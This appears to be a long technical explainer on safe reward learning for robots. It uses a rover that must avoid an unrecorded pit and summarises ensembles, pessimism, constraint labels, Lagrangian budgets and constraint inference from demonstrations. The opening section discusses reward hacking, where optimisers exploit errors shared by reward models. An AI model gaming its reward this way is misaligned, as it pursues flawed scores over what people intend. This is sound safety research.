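Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much disagreement can reveal. They study models that judge text, but the algebra applies to any group of scores. Suppose each member's error is the sum of a part $c$ that all members share and a part $u_j$ of its own. If these parts are independent and the members' own errors all have the same variance, then for $J$ members

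$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)=\operatorname{Var}(c)+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J},\qquad \mathbb E[D]=\frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u)$$

Here $\bar e$ is the error of the average score, and $D$ is the disagreement, the average squared distance of the members' scores from their mean. Averaging reduces the members' own errors but not the shared one. The shared error doesn't affect $D$, so $D$ can be low even when the shared error is large.

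Afrin and Shihab also prove that no other calculation on the scores alone can recover the shared error without further assumptions. Lowering an option's true quality and raising every member's error by the same amount leaves all the scores unchanged. If five reward models all give the pit zero, their scores are the same whether the pit is harmless or carries a 50-point penalty.

Adding members helps little when their errors are strongly correlated. In Afrin and Shihab's formula, $J$ members with an average correlation of $\rho$ are worth

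$$\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.9, five members are worth about 1.09, and a hundred are worth 1.11.

The remaining error can do more harm when the search is more thorough. For an optimizer that picks the best-scoring of $K$ candidates, Afrin and Shihab bound the expected regret relative to the truly best candidate by $2\sqrt{2v_e\log K}$, where $v_e$ limits the spread of the error in the average score. Going from 10 candidates to 10,000 doubles this bound. They caution that the measured variance may be too small to use for $v_e$. This is a serious problem for hazards, because an error of 50 points on one route in a thousand adds little to the variance but determines which route the planner picks.

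Calibrating an ensemble means checking that its members disagree more where their scores are more wrong. This requires an outside measure of how good the behaviour is. Held-out safe comparisons can be used to check calibration on the kinds of behaviour they cover, but not in hazardous areas, which they leave out. Afrin and Shihab cite a study of language reward models by Gleave and Irving, in which estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to actual error.

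Afrin and Shihab show that noise in the outside measure looks exactly like an error shared by all the members. They recommend two outside measures with independent errors, preferably based on different mechanisms. For the rover, a programmer might use a simulated tilt sensor and a person watching the simulation, as long as the simulator includes the pit.

Ensemble members can also be made more varied. Afrin and Shihab report that Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of language reward models benefit more from differences introduced before fine-tuning than during it. Even then, all members shared some errors. For a rover with a linear reward model, a programmer could draw each member's starting pit weight from between −50 and +50, and training on safe comparisons would not change that spread. In a network that takes camera images, it is much less clear which weights to vary.

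### Recent tests

Some recent work on control instead treats reward uncertainty as a reason to visit a state. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) adds a bonus wherever its reward models disagree, to encourage a drone's policy to explore. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) does something similar on simulated manipulation tasks, with a script answering the comparisons. Its planner sums the predicted reward and bonuses for uncertainty about the reward, the effects of each action and later rewards. On average, it learned from fewer interactions than methods without such bonuses.

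An uncertainty bonus makes sense in a simulator, where visiting an uncertain state leads to new comparisons that determine its score, but it would be disastrous for the rover. If the pit weight is equally likely to be anywhere between −50 and +50, its standard deviation is about 29, so adding one standard deviation raises the short route's score from 8 to 37. The more fully the estimate reflects uncertainty about the pit, the larger the bonus for driving into it. Nabail and colleagues stop planning with the bonus once they have used all their allotted comparisons, but they then switch to a policy that doesn't penalise uncertainty.

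*MOBODY* (2025) trains seven models to predict the next state and subtracts a penalty from the reward where their predictions differ. This discourages actions with unpredictable results, but the rover can accurately predict that driving forward will take it into the pit. It misjudges how bad that is, and the penalty doesn't correct this because it depends only on how much the predictions of the next state differ.

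Some more direct evidence comes from control. Zhu and colleagues cite Shin and colleagues (2023), who trained pessimistic policies on rewards learned from preferences and found that they performed better. But better average performance doesn't show whether a robot avoids a hazard missing from its data. To test that, one could train the ensemble only on safe comparisons, have a planner maximise the penalised score, and count how often the robot enters the hazard.

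Other recent work concerns language models. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains against the lowest reward in an ensemble. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) examines a different kind of caution, and found that keeping a model closer to a reference model while it learned from fixed data led it to exploit the reward more when it later learned from its own outputs. The result may not carry over to robots, but it is a reason to keep a penalty in place when training a policy further on the same reward.

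### What the robot gives up

The guarantee compares the chosen policy only with policies that the data cover well. Suppose someone builds a sound bridge over the pit, so the rover has a 5-step route with a true total of 10 − 2.5 = 7.5. No recording includes a bridge, so its weight could be as low as −50, and the route's worst score is −42.5. The rover keeps to the safe route and loses 1.5 points on every trip. This is small compared with the 48-point loss that the rover avoids, but it would be larger if the operators had recorded only slow, roundabout routes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in Lavaland, where a cautious robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

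Pessimism can fail when every route includes something unfamiliar. Suppose a harmless patch of gravel, which appears in none of the recordings, now covers one cell of the safe route. That route's worst-case score is 6 − 50 = −44, while the short route through the pit still scores −42. Both routes lose the same 50 points for an unfamiliar cell, so the rover chooses the one through the pit because it is shorter.

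One way to reduce this drawback is to make the caution temporary. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combines worst-case planning with questions to a person, whose answers narrow the range of possible rewards. The robot can use the bridge or the gravel once it has learned that they are harmless, but until then it needs something safe to do.

The rover can stand still when its other options look bad. Standing still scores 0 if waiting carries no penalty, which is higher than both −44 and −42. A drone in flight can't simply stop its motors, so its operators would need to record safe landings from many positions to make landing a familiar option when everything else looks bad.

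## Labelling unsafe behaviour separately from preference

Pessimistic scoring keeps the rover out of the pit by treating everything unfamiliar as possibly terrible, so it also keeps the rover off a sound bridge. A person who knows what a pit does can tell the two apart. Besides asking which of two clips is better, we can ask whether each clip is safe and store the answer separately, as a constraint label. Then nobody has to decide how many points to deduct for falling into a pit. But this requires clips of unsafe behaviour, which careful operators try to avoid producing.

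### A budget instead of a penalty

From the labels, a program fits a cost function $c(s,a)$. In the simplest version, the cost is 1 for an unsafe state and action and 0 for everything else. The optimizer then solves a constrained problem:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_\pi[\hat R]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E_\pi[C]\le d$$

Here $C$ is the total cost of a run, and the budget $d$ is the highest average cost the policy may incur.

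If someone correctly labels the pit cell unsafe and sets the budget to zero, the optimizer can't choose the short route, which has a cost of 1. The reward model may still give the pit a weight of 0, or even +50, but this no longer affects the choice because the optimizer compares only permitted routes.

A penalty has to outweigh the points the rover gains by entering the hazard. The short route scores 2 points more than the safe one, so a penalty of 3 is enough. If the owner is in a hurry and raises the step penalty from 0.5 to 5, the short route scores 20 points more, and a penalty of 3 no longer keeps the rover out. A very large penalty would work in both cases, but it can make learning harder. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) subtracted 10 points for each unsafe step in their simulated tasks because larger penalties significantly harmed exploration.

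The zero budget also handles uncertain dangers. A route with a 10% chance of ending in the pit has an expected cost of 0.1, which is over the budget. The rover took that route when it relied on a learned pit weight of −15 instead of −50. With the constraint, the program only has to recognise that the pit is unsafe and doesn't need to learn how bad it is.

But a zero budget may leave the rover unable to move. If wet clay gives even the safe route a 0.1% chance of a slide into the pit, the rover can meet the budget only by standing still. The owner might then raise the budget to 0.002. Because the budget applies to the average, a policy could use up the remainder by deliberately taking the short route about once in a thousand trips.

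### The Lagrangian method

The usual way to solve the constrained problem is to turn the constraint into a penalty whose size the program adjusts. It introduces a multiplier $\lambda\ge0$ and defines the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=\mathbb E_\pi[\hat R]-\lambda\big(\mathbb E_\pi[C]-d\big)$$

The optimizer looks for a policy that makes $L$ large. After each round, the program updates the multiplier with a step size $\eta$:

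$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta(\mathbb E_\pi[C]-d)\big)$$

The multiplier rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under. With $\eta=0.5$ and a zero budget, the rover starts at $\lambda=0$ and takes the short route, which scores 8 points against 6 for the safe one. Each round on the short route adds 0.5 to the multiplier. After four rounds the routes tie, and at $\lambda=2.5$ the short route scores 5.5, so the rover switches to the safe one. For the owner in a hurry, the same program would keep raising the multiplier until it passed 20.

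The Lagrangian method finds a safe policy, but the rover has to choose the pit at least four times before the multiplier is large enough. These choices are harmless in a simulator or in calculations on old recordings, whereas on hardware each one would require a new rover.

### Marks on segments

The simplest label marks a segment of a recording as "safe" or "unsafe". In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) ask an evaluator to mark a segment unsafe if it contains even one unsafe state. The program then has to infer which state made it unsafe.

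If $p(s,a)$ is the estimated probability that a state and action are safe, the probability that a whole segment is safe is the product over its steps. This product is hard to train on. Over 1,000 steps that are each 99% likely to be safe, it is about 0.00004. Chirra and colleagues instead give every step the label of its segment and train an ordinary classifier on the steps. Its best possible estimate is

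$$p(s,a)=\frac{n_{\text{safe}}(s,a)}{n_{\text{safe}}(s,a)+n_{\text{unsafe}}(s,a)}$$

where the two counts are how often the step appears in safe and in unsafe segments. A step has a cost of 1 if this estimate is below one half.

The pit cell appears only in unsafe segments, so its estimate is correctly 0. If the cell just before it appears in three unsafe segments and one safe one, its estimate is 0.25, and the program wrongly treats that harmless cell as unsafe. Chirra and colleagues prove that, with enough feedback, the program makes only this kind of error, so a policy that stays within budget on the learned cost also stays within budget on the true cost. Their proof assumes that every state and action has appeared in the feedback.

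The method was tested on eleven simulated control tasks, with a script that labelled segments using the true cost. In seven, it came within about 80% of the best run of an algorithm that knew the true cost. Three further driving scenarios required labels on single steps, because an untrained car drove so badly that every long segment would have been unsafe. The classifier needs both safe and unsafe examples to learn the difference.

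### Stop signals

A person gives a stop signal by watching a run and pressing a button when it starts to look dangerous. In 2023, Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek studied how to learn constraints from this kind of feedback. The signal has a time attached, unlike a label on a whole segment, so the program has fewer steps to consider as the cause. The signal can also come before any damage, which makes it attractive for a machine that must not crash.

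The signal's timing is only approximate. If the rover moves at 0.5 metres per second and the supervisor takes 0.6 seconds to react, the rover is 30 centimetres past the spot that caused alarm when the signal arrives. The recording also ends there, so nobody learns whether the rover would have fallen in. A nervous supervisor will stop some harmless runs, and with a zero budget each false alarm can close off a usable route.

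Kazantzidis and colleagues get more out of each judgement in another way, by asking people to justify their preferences.

### Rating gaits in an exoskeleton

A rating on an ordered scale can combine a safety label with a judgement of quality. *ROIAL* (Li, Tucker and colleagues, 2020) used such ratings to learn how people feel about different gaits in Atalante, a motorised lower-body exoskeleton. Three non-disabled people took part. The gaits varied in step length, step duration, and how far the pelvis rolled and pitched, which gave 1,750 combinations.

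Each person tried 40 gaits and rated every one on a four-point scale:

- **Very bad:** the user feels unsafe, or so uncomfortable that they never want to repeat the gait.
- **Bad:** the user dislikes the gait but does not feel unsafe.
- **Neutral:** the user would be willing to try it again.
- **Good:** the user would be willing to walk this way for a long time.

They could also say whether they preferred the current gait to the previous one. A four-point rating carries up to two bits of information, while a comparison carries up to one. The comparisons help distinguish between gaits that received the same rating.

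Li and colleagues call the very bad gaits the region of avoidance. Their algorithm keeps an estimate $\hat f(a)$ of how much the user likes each gait $a$, along with a standard deviation $\hat\sigma(a)$. Before each trial it draws 500 gaits at random and keeps those that satisfy

$$\hat f(a)+k\,\hat\sigma(a)>b_1$$

where $b_1$ is the boundary between "very bad" and "bad", and $k$ sets how optimistic the algorithm is. From the gaits that remain, it chooses the one whose rating and comparison should be most informative.

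With the exoskeleton, $k$ was 0.45. If a gait's estimate is 0.1 below the boundary with a standard deviation of 0.4, adding $k$ standard deviations puts it 0.08 above the boundary, so the user may have to try a gait that is probably very bad. SafeOpt would reject this gait because it requires the pessimistic end of the estimate to be above the threshold.

The algorithm's goal is to minimise the error outside the region of avoidance:

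$$\text{Error}=\sum_{a\,\notin\,\text{region of avoidance}}\big|f(a)-\hat f(a)\big|$$

Errors inside the unsafe region don't matter, whatever their size. This suits a constraint, because a planner that never enters the region needs only an accurate boundary, not an estimate of how unpleasant each gait inside is.

The first 30 trials trained the model, and the last 10 tested it without the user's knowledge. Most of the predicted ratings were within one category of the user's own. That is a loose standard on a four-point scale, because a model that always answered "neutral" would be within one category of every rating except "very bad". To spare the users, Li and colleagues also left out of the test any gaits that the model predicted would be "very bad". The human trials therefore provide little evidence of how accurately the algorithm drew the boundary that matters most for safety.

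In simulation, lowering $k$ reduced the number of visits to the region of avoidance. With $k=-0.45$, the algorithm was somewhat cautious but still predicted preferences outside the region about as well as when it could try anything.

Even so, the method finds the region of bad gaits by having people try some of them. Li and colleagues argue that safe exploration methods are too conservative for their setting, where an occasional bad gait is tolerable. They generated all the gaits with a procedure designed for stable walking, so a poor choice mostly meant discomfort or a fright. A rover can't learn about the pit this way, because it couldn't continue to the next trial after falling in.

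### Preferences and safety marks together

*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) combines both kinds of feedback without fitting a reward model or a cost model. For each pair of recorded segments, a judge says which does the task better and marks each one safe or unsafe. The policy first learns to imitate all the recordings. Training then makes the actions in safe segments more likely and those in unsafe ones less likely, while also fitting the policy to the preferences.

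The policy also serves as a classifier. It predicts that a segment is "safe" if the probability of the segment's actions, relative to the original imitation policy, has risen more than the average segment's. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the constraint that the average probability of the correct label must reach a set level, such as 0.95.

The main tests used 10,000 pairs per task from existing simulator recordings, with a script supplying the labels. These recordings contain many unsafe examples. In the four tasks for which Gong and colleagues list counts, between 6,946 and 16,626 of the 20,000 segments were unsafe, depending on the task and the strictness of the limit.

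The average cost was within the limit on 31 of 38 tasks. A version of the older approach, which first fits separate reward and cost models, stayed within the limit on about a dozen. The failures could be large, though. For example, a hopping robot with a speed limit incurred nearly six times the permitted cost.

In one experiment, Gong and colleagues removed every pair of segments in which the preferred one was unsafe, which also removed the pairs with two unsafe segments. Across eight tasks, the average reward fell from 0.41 to 0.05, and the average safety cost rose from 0.81 to 1.77, where 1 is the limit. The reward fell in all eight tasks, but the cost rose in only three, where it went far above the limit. The smaller dataset is probably not the main reason for these changes, since 2,000 unfiltered pairs worked about as well as 10,000.

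The study also tested whether asking about safety separately helps. People judged recordings of two simulated driving tasks, giving separate safety feedback in one round and a single overall preference covering both progress and safety in another. Policies trained on the separate feedback drove safely in 87% of runs at an intersection and 83% at a U-turn, compared with 80% and 73% for policies trained on the overall preference. Each figure comes from about 30 test runs, so the differences amount to two or three runs.

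### Getting the size of the cost right

When the budget is above zero, the size of the learned cost matters. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* that costs often have a heavy tail, because one collision can leave a robot in a position that leads to many more. Suppose nine runs each have a cost of 10 and a tenth has a cost of 200. The average is 29, which exceeds a budget of 20. A model that ranks all ten runs correctly but estimates the worst at 60 gives an average of 15, so the policy appears safe.

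They fit the cost both to comparisons of which run is safer, using the Bradley–Terry model, and to labels that mark each run as safe or unsafe. A label works like a comparison with an imaginary run exactly at the safety limit, whose learned cost is set to zero. The model's probability that a run with learned cost $\hat C$ is unsafe is therefore $\sigma(\hat C)$, where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$.

To correct the underestimate, they add a dead zone of width $\delta$ above the limit. For a run labelled unsafe, the loss becomes

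$$-\log\sigma(\hat C-\delta)$$

so training pushes the cost of the run well past zero instead of just over it. Take an unsafe run with a learned cost of 0.5. Without a dead zone its loss is 0.47, and with $\delta=1$ it is 0.97. The force pushing its cost upwards also grows, from 0.38 to 0.62.

The table shows the average true cost after training on three simulated navigation tasks, in which each collision costs 1:

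| Task | Limit | Trained on true cost | Ordinary Bradley–Terry fit | Li, Ruan and Geng's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 20.7 | 27.0 | 18.5 |
| Push | 35 | 36.2 | 41.9 | 34.9 |
| Button | 40 | 38.3 | 50.8 | 37.5 |

The dead zone seems to account for most of the improvement, though the method has other new parts. When Li, Ruan and Geng set $\delta$ to zero, the cost in the Goal task rose to 28.1. Prediction accuracy would not have revealed the difference. On the Button task, the ordinary fit classified runs slightly more accurately (82% against 80%), but its policy went well over the limit.

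A policy that counts as safe in the Goal task still has about 18 collisions in an episode of 1,000 steps. These benchmarks test whether an algorithm can keep its average number of collisions within a limit, which is useful when collisions are minor but much less useful for a hazard that the robot must never touch.

A script labelled 20,000 queries per task. In 18,000 of them, the runs came from an agent trained to stay within the true limit. Such an agent ends up close to the limit, with a cost of 20.7 against a limit of 20 in the Goal task, so its runs probably include many on each side. The other 2,000 queries covered runs by the new policy during training. Without these, the cost in the Goal task was 22.7. A robot that has to get everything right before its first run could not make this correction.

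### Safety that everyone agrees on

People with different goals may still dislike the same dangers. Lin and Brown try to recover this shared dislike from ordinary comparisons, without safety labels. Their simulated users have different goals, such as reaching different corners of a map, but the same penalty for unsafe steps.

They prove that if the penalty is more than twice the trajectory's length times the largest reward per step, a single reward model fitted to unlimited comparisons from all the users ranks every safe trajectory above every unsafe one. For 64 steps with rewards of at most 1, this guarantee requires a penalty above 128, but they used 10. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the learned rewards in their experiments did favour safe behaviour.

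The difficulty comes when someone adds this learned reward to the reward for a new task. It also contains the users' own goals. If most users like to drive slowly, the robot will be reluctant to drive fast even where speed is harmless. Lin and Brown compared several approaches on six simulated tasks. Their scale sets the reward of an algorithm with access to the true safety penalty at 1, and the cost of one that ignores safety at 1:

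| What the robot learned from | Task reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| New task's reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| That reward plus mixed preferences, equally weighted | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| That reward plus preferences about safety only | 1.04 | 0.01 |
| Skills learned from mixed preferences | 0.92–0.93 | 0.02–0.03 |

The last row shows their own method, which lets the robot choose only among skills that some group of users would approve of. It does well without separate safety feedback, but a simpler method using preferences about safety alone does slightly better. This is stronger evidence for asking about safety separately than Gong and colleagues' small driving test, although it also comes from simulated users.

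These results also depend on having many examples of unsafe behaviour. To get a mixture of safe and unsafe runs, Lin and Brown had the agents that produced the recordings ignore safety for the first half of their training steps and take the penalty into account for the second half. Chirra and colleagues' agents produced unsafe examples themselves by breaking the limits as they learned.

### When every label is "safe"

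If a guard or a careful operator keeps the rover out of the pit, an honest judge marks every recording "safe". A classifier that labels every recording "safe" will then fit these labels perfectly and pass any test on held-out recordings.

When no run is labelled unsafe, $n_{\text{unsafe}}$ is zero everywhere in the method of Chirra and colleagues, so every recorded step gets a probability of 1. For the pit, both counts are zero, so the estimate is 0 divided by 0. In the method of Li, Ruan and Geng, the dead zone appears only in the loss for unsafe runs, so it drops out. The remaining label loss is lowest when every run has the lowest possible cost. Their method also adjusts the dead zone until the predicted share of unsafe runs matches the labelled share, which is zero.

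More recordings do not help if they come from a source that never includes the hazard. Gong and colleagues prove that a policy's safety score on $N$ labelled segments approaches its expected score at a rate of about $1/\sqrt N$, where the expectation is over segments drawn from the same source as the recordings. They present this as assurance that the policy will stay safe in use, but if the source never includes a pit, the theorem holds and the rover can still drive into one. Similarly, a thousand independent runs without an accident show with 95% confidence that the accident rate is below about 0.3%, but only for the same operators driving in the same way.

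Even when all the clips are safe, it can be useful to ask people which of two routes is safer, as in the comparisons used by Li, Ruan and Geng. They would probably pick the one further from the pit, so the learned cost would tend to rise towards the edge and beyond it. But these comparisons don't determine where the cost becomes unacceptable. Inferring that limit without any unsafe examples requires further assumptions, such as that the operators had a reason for their detours.

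### A few real accidents

A company that has run robots for years may have records of past falls and collisions, and even a few could be valuable. Suppose five old logs end in the pit, all passing through the cell just before it, and 200 safe recordings also cross that cell. By the counting formula, the pit cell has a safe probability of 0, and the cell before it has 200/205, or about 0.98. The safe recordings alone could not show that the pit was dangerous, but combined with a few accident logs they help show which other cells are safe.

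This works well for a grid. With a neural network, five accidents among thousands of safe runs can have little effect on training unless the program gives them extra weight. Gong and colleagues found that such weights made a large difference even in their data, where unsafe examples were common. Removing the weights raised the average cost on four tasks from 0.29 to 3.72. With only five accidents, each would need a very large weight, and one mislabelled log could then seriously distort what the network learns.

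Old records also cover only accidents that have already happened, often to a different machine. Logs from an earlier version of the machine may lack data from the sensor that would have shown the danger, and people may have reported the dramatic crashes but not the minor ones.

### Simulated crashes and cheaper robots

A simulator can produce unsafe examples in any quantity, and a script can label them. All four recent methods relied on this for their main control experiments. For the driving tasks with human judges, Gong and colleagues trained a group of policies with different cost functions and saved copies at intermediate stages of training. The partly trained copies drove in a wide range of ways, so nobody had to stage each mistake.

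Simulation is a good source of data on known dangers, such as walls, drops and people, but it rarely covers dangers that nobody thought to include. The simulated contact forces in a fall may also differ from the real ones.

Another option is to collect examples of accidents with a cheap robot. Chirra and colleagues tested a version of this in simulation. They learned a cost function while training a simple robot called Point, then used it unchanged to train a robot with a different body, called Doggo. To make the transfer possible, they gave the cost function only readings about the surroundings, such as the distance to obstacles, and none about the robot's own body.

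In a task with boundaries, Doggo broke the limit on 0.18% of steps with the borrowed cost function and 0.63% with the true one. In a task with obstacles, its average cost was 37.3 with the borrowed function and 40.9 with the true one, against a limit of 40. It earned somewhat less reward with the borrowed function in both tasks. These results come from three random seeds, and the same places were off limits to both robots. Real hazards depend more on the robot's body. A kerb that a legged robot steps over could tip the rover, and a small drone may bounce off a wall that would destroy a large drone.

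### Archives of bad runs

Most failures in large collections of robot recordings are failures at the task, such as dropping a mushroom. A separate safety label would make these recordings more useful for learning about danger. Someone could search them for sudden spikes in force or tilt, watch the clips, and mark any that show a dangerous collision. This would take some labour but wouldn't require any new accidents.

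People can also mark a run unsafe when no accident happened. The exoskeleton users could call a gait very bad because it felt unsafe, even if they didn't fall. A judge could likewise mark a clip of the rover skidding near the pit as unsafe. A few such marks would give the classifier both safe and unsafe labels, if the archive contains close calls and judges can recognise them. Careful operators have few close calls, so the most useful clips may come from their early practice runs.

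### Failures made by editing

When failures are scarce, programmers can make examples of failure from examples of success. Liang and colleagues did this for Robometer by rewinding parts of videos and pairing videos with the wrong instructions. Both techniques take little effort and help a reward model recognise lost progress and wrong goals.

Neither rewinding a clip of a safe run nor pairing it with a different instruction gives the program any data from which to learn the pit weight. A rewound clip shows the rover backing away from the goal, but every frame still shows safe ground, and a new instruction doesn't change the frames. Labelling rewound clips "unsafe" would be harmful, because the classifier would learn that backing up is dangerous.

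To represent a hazard, an edit has to add something that was not in the recording. If the rover has a pit sensor, a programmer can copy a safe trajectory, change one sensor reading from 0 to 1 and label the copy unsafe. That single example could be enough to rule out the short route. With camera images, the programmer would need convincing pictures of a pit from the rover's point of view, in different light and at different distances. Otherwise the classifier may learn to detect the editing instead of the pit.

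## Inferring limits from safe behaviour alone

A team that has no accident log, realistic simulator or convincing edited images has only its safe recordings. These still contain some information about danger, because the operators chose where to drive. The team can certify combinations of behaviour that people have already shown to be safe, but this assumes that the limits have a certain mathematical form. It can also treat a shortcut that nobody took as evidence that the shortcut was off limits, which assumes that the operators were competent.

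### Mixtures of safe policies

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, start with several policies that are safe but may pursue different goals. They call their method CoCoRL. It assumes that every limit is a cap on a weighted sum of a policy's average feature totals, $\Phi(\pi)$. Limit $j$ has unknown weights $\varphi_j$ and an unknown cap $\xi_j$:

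$$\varphi_j\cdot\Phi(\pi)\le\xi_j$$

Suppose $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ both satisfy this, and at the start of each run the robot picks $\pi_1$ with probability $\lambda$ and $\pi_2$ otherwise. The average cost of the mixture is

$$\lambda\,\varphi_j\cdot\Phi(\pi_1)+(1-\lambda)\,\varphi_j\cdot\Phi(\pi_2)\le\xi_j$$

so the mixture is safe too, whatever the weights and caps are. The theorem covers every policy whose average feature totals match those of some mixture of the demonstrations. These totals form the convex hull of the demonstrated ones, the shape inside a rubber band stretched around them.

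For example, suppose a rover's behaviour is measured by three features: seconds of fast driving, seconds on a slope, and pit cells entered. One operator's policy has totals of (6, 0, 0) and another's has (0, 4, 0). The hull is the line segment between these points, so a policy with totals of (3, 2, 0) is certified. The short route through the pit enters one pit cell, and no mixture of the two operators' policies enters any. The rover therefore stays out of the pit even if its reward model gives pit cells a weight of +50.

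A policy with totals of (3, 1, 0) isn't certified either, although it drives less on slopes than the certified one. The method doesn't assume that less of a feature is safer, because for some features, such as distance from an edge, more is safer. Lindner and colleagues prove that for any policy outside the hull, there are goals and limits under which every demonstration was optimal and that policy is unsafe. So without further assumptions, no method can guarantee the safety of a larger set. But being outside the hull is not evidence that a policy is dangerous, because a route over a sound bridge can be outside it, as can a route into the pit.

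The guarantee depends on the features. Suppose the only feature is the rover's average sideways position. One operator passes 2 metres to the left of the pit and another passes 2 metres to the right. An equal mixture of the two routes has an average position of zero, and so does a route straight through the pit. The hull would certify that route, because no cap on average position can express "stay out of the pit". On a small grid, a programmer can avoid this by using the time spent in each cell as the features. Certified policies then enter only cells that the demonstrators entered.

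### How well the safe set works

Lindner and colleagues tested the method on 10-by-10 grids with limits on how often an agent could visit certain cells. It consistently produced safe policies, and with more demonstrations their rewards approached the maximum possible for a safe policy. Methods that inferred a reward from the demonstrations produced policies that broke the limits.

They also simulated a car at a four-way intersection. The demonstrations showed only left and right turns, and the new task was to go straight. The method stayed safe but needed about 200 demonstrations to earn a high reward. When the optimizer couldn't find a policy inside the hull, the car stopped before the intersection. The features included indicators for crashing and leaving the street, so the programmers had already named the main hazards.

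If the reward is linear, a mixture of policies never scores higher than the best policy in it, so a rover with such a reward model would do no better under this method than by repeating its best recorded policy. The method is more useful when the surroundings change. In the grid tests, replaying old policies became unsafe once the effects of the agent's actions changed, while optimizing within the learned limits stayed safe.

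To apply this to comparison data, a program can build the hull from the recordings and use people's choices only for the reward. But the theorem needs each policy's average totals, and a single clip is only one sample. Lindner and colleagues give a sufficient number of runs per policy:

$$n_{\text{runs}}>\frac{d\,\log(mk/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)}$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, $m$ the number of limits, $k$ the number of policies, $\epsilon$ the permitted overshoot and $\delta$ the permitted chance of exceeding it. With 10 features, 3 limits, 200 policies, $\epsilon=0.1$, $\delta=0.05$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, the formula requires about 47,000 runs of each policy. Far fewer runs may be enough in practice, but the guarantee would not hold.

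### Shortcuts that nobody took

In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) get more information from each recording by assuming that the demonstrator was trying to be efficient. They also assume that the program is given a measure of each route's efficiency and a model of how the robot moves. If a more efficient route was physically possible and an optimal demonstrator didn't take it, that route must have broken a limit that the program wasn't given.

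Suppose an operator takes the rover's 8-step route although a 4-step route leads to the same goal. At least one of the three cells between start and goal on the shorter route must then be forbidden. If other recordings cross two of those cells, the third must be the forbidden one. The program has located the pit without anyone driving into it. In general, it looks for a map $O$, with 1 for forbidden cells and 0 for permitted ones, such that

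$$\sum_{z\in\text{recorded route}}O(z)=0,\qquad \sum_{z\in\text{cheaper route}}O(z)\ge1$$

Chou and colleagues give an example on a 5-by-5 grid, which has about 34 million possible maps of safe and unsafe cells. Four demonstrations reduce these to 256 if the program only marks the visited cells as safe. If it also considers the better routes that the demonstrations didn't take, 3 maps remain.

The method can prove only that cells near the edge of a forbidden region are unsafe. Any route to the middle of a wide pit crosses its edge first, so the operator may have avoided the middle only because the edge is unsafe. This limitation matters little for a rover that also has to cross the edge to reach the middle.

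This inference suits the problem of a missing pit penalty well. An optimizer leaves the recorded routes when it finds one with a higher learned score, and the inference marks any such higher-scoring route as suspect. But applied strictly, it also stops the robot from ever improving on its operators. The 5-step route over a new bridge beats the recorded route too, so the program would treat the bridge as forbidden.

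Chou and colleagues relax the assumption for imperfect demonstrators. If an operator's routes cost at most $1+\delta$ times the optimum, only routes whose cost is below the recorded cost divided by $1+\delta$ must be unsafe. If cost is counted in steps, the rover's 4-step shortcut is still suspect provided the operator's routes are always less than twice as long as necessary. The 5-step bridge is no longer suspect once $\delta$ reaches 0.6.

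Recordings made for comparison are a poor fit for this method because operators may deliberately vary their driving to give judges something to compare. Suppose the data include an 8-step route and a 10-step route to the same goal, both safe. If the program treats the 10-step route as the operator's best effort, the 8-step route must be forbidden, so no map can fit both recordings. A programmer could keep only the best recording for each start and goal, but would still have to know that the operator was trying to find a short route.

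### The most likely constraint

In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) replace the perfect demonstrator with one who usually picks good routes. If $C$ is the set of forbidden states and actions, the probability of a permitted route $A$ is

$$P(A\mid C)=\frac{e^{\beta R(A)}}{\sum_{A'\text{ permitted by }C}e^{\beta R(A')}}$$

where $\beta$ measures how reliably the demonstrator picks high rewards. Forbidding a route removes it from the sum, which makes the remaining routes more likely. Suppose the rover has only the safe route, which scores 6, and the short one, which scores 8 without a pit penalty. With $\beta=1$, an operator free to use both would choose the safe route 12% of the time. If the short route is forbidden, the operator always chooses the safe one. Five recordings that all take the safe route are therefore about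 42,000 times more likely if the short route is forbidden.

Under the formula, removing a constraint that fits the data never makes the data more likely, so the most likely explanation of any dataset is that everything unrecorded is forbidden. To avoid this, Scobee and Sastry add one constraint at a time, starting with the one that rules out the most likely unused routes. They stop when another constraint barely improves the fit.

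Researchers tried inferring limits from recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle in the middle of the floor. The program correctly found the obstacle, but it also marked three places where there was nothing. In simulated grids, false constraints were more common with fewer demonstrations.

The method can also miss real constraints. If the pit was far from every efficient route, operators had no reason to go near it, so their absence is not evidence of danger. If a rover later starts on the other side of the pit, the inferred constraints will not keep it from driving in.

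### Danger or ignorance

An operator may also leave a shortcut unused because they don't know it exists. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) showed people a map on which someone walked to a doughnut shop although the same chain had a nearer branch. Some participants thought the walker preferred the farther shop, and others thought the walker didn't know about the nearer one. Their model infers preferences and beliefs together, but they stress that a few actions are often not enough to tell which explanation is right.

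Suppose the rover's owner initially gives the shortcut a 1% chance of being dangerous. One operator then records five runs and never uses it. Let $q$ be the probability that the operator knew about the shortcut, and assume that anyone who knew about a dangerous one would avoid it. An operator who knew about a safe one would still avoid it on 12% of runs, as before. Bayes' rule gives

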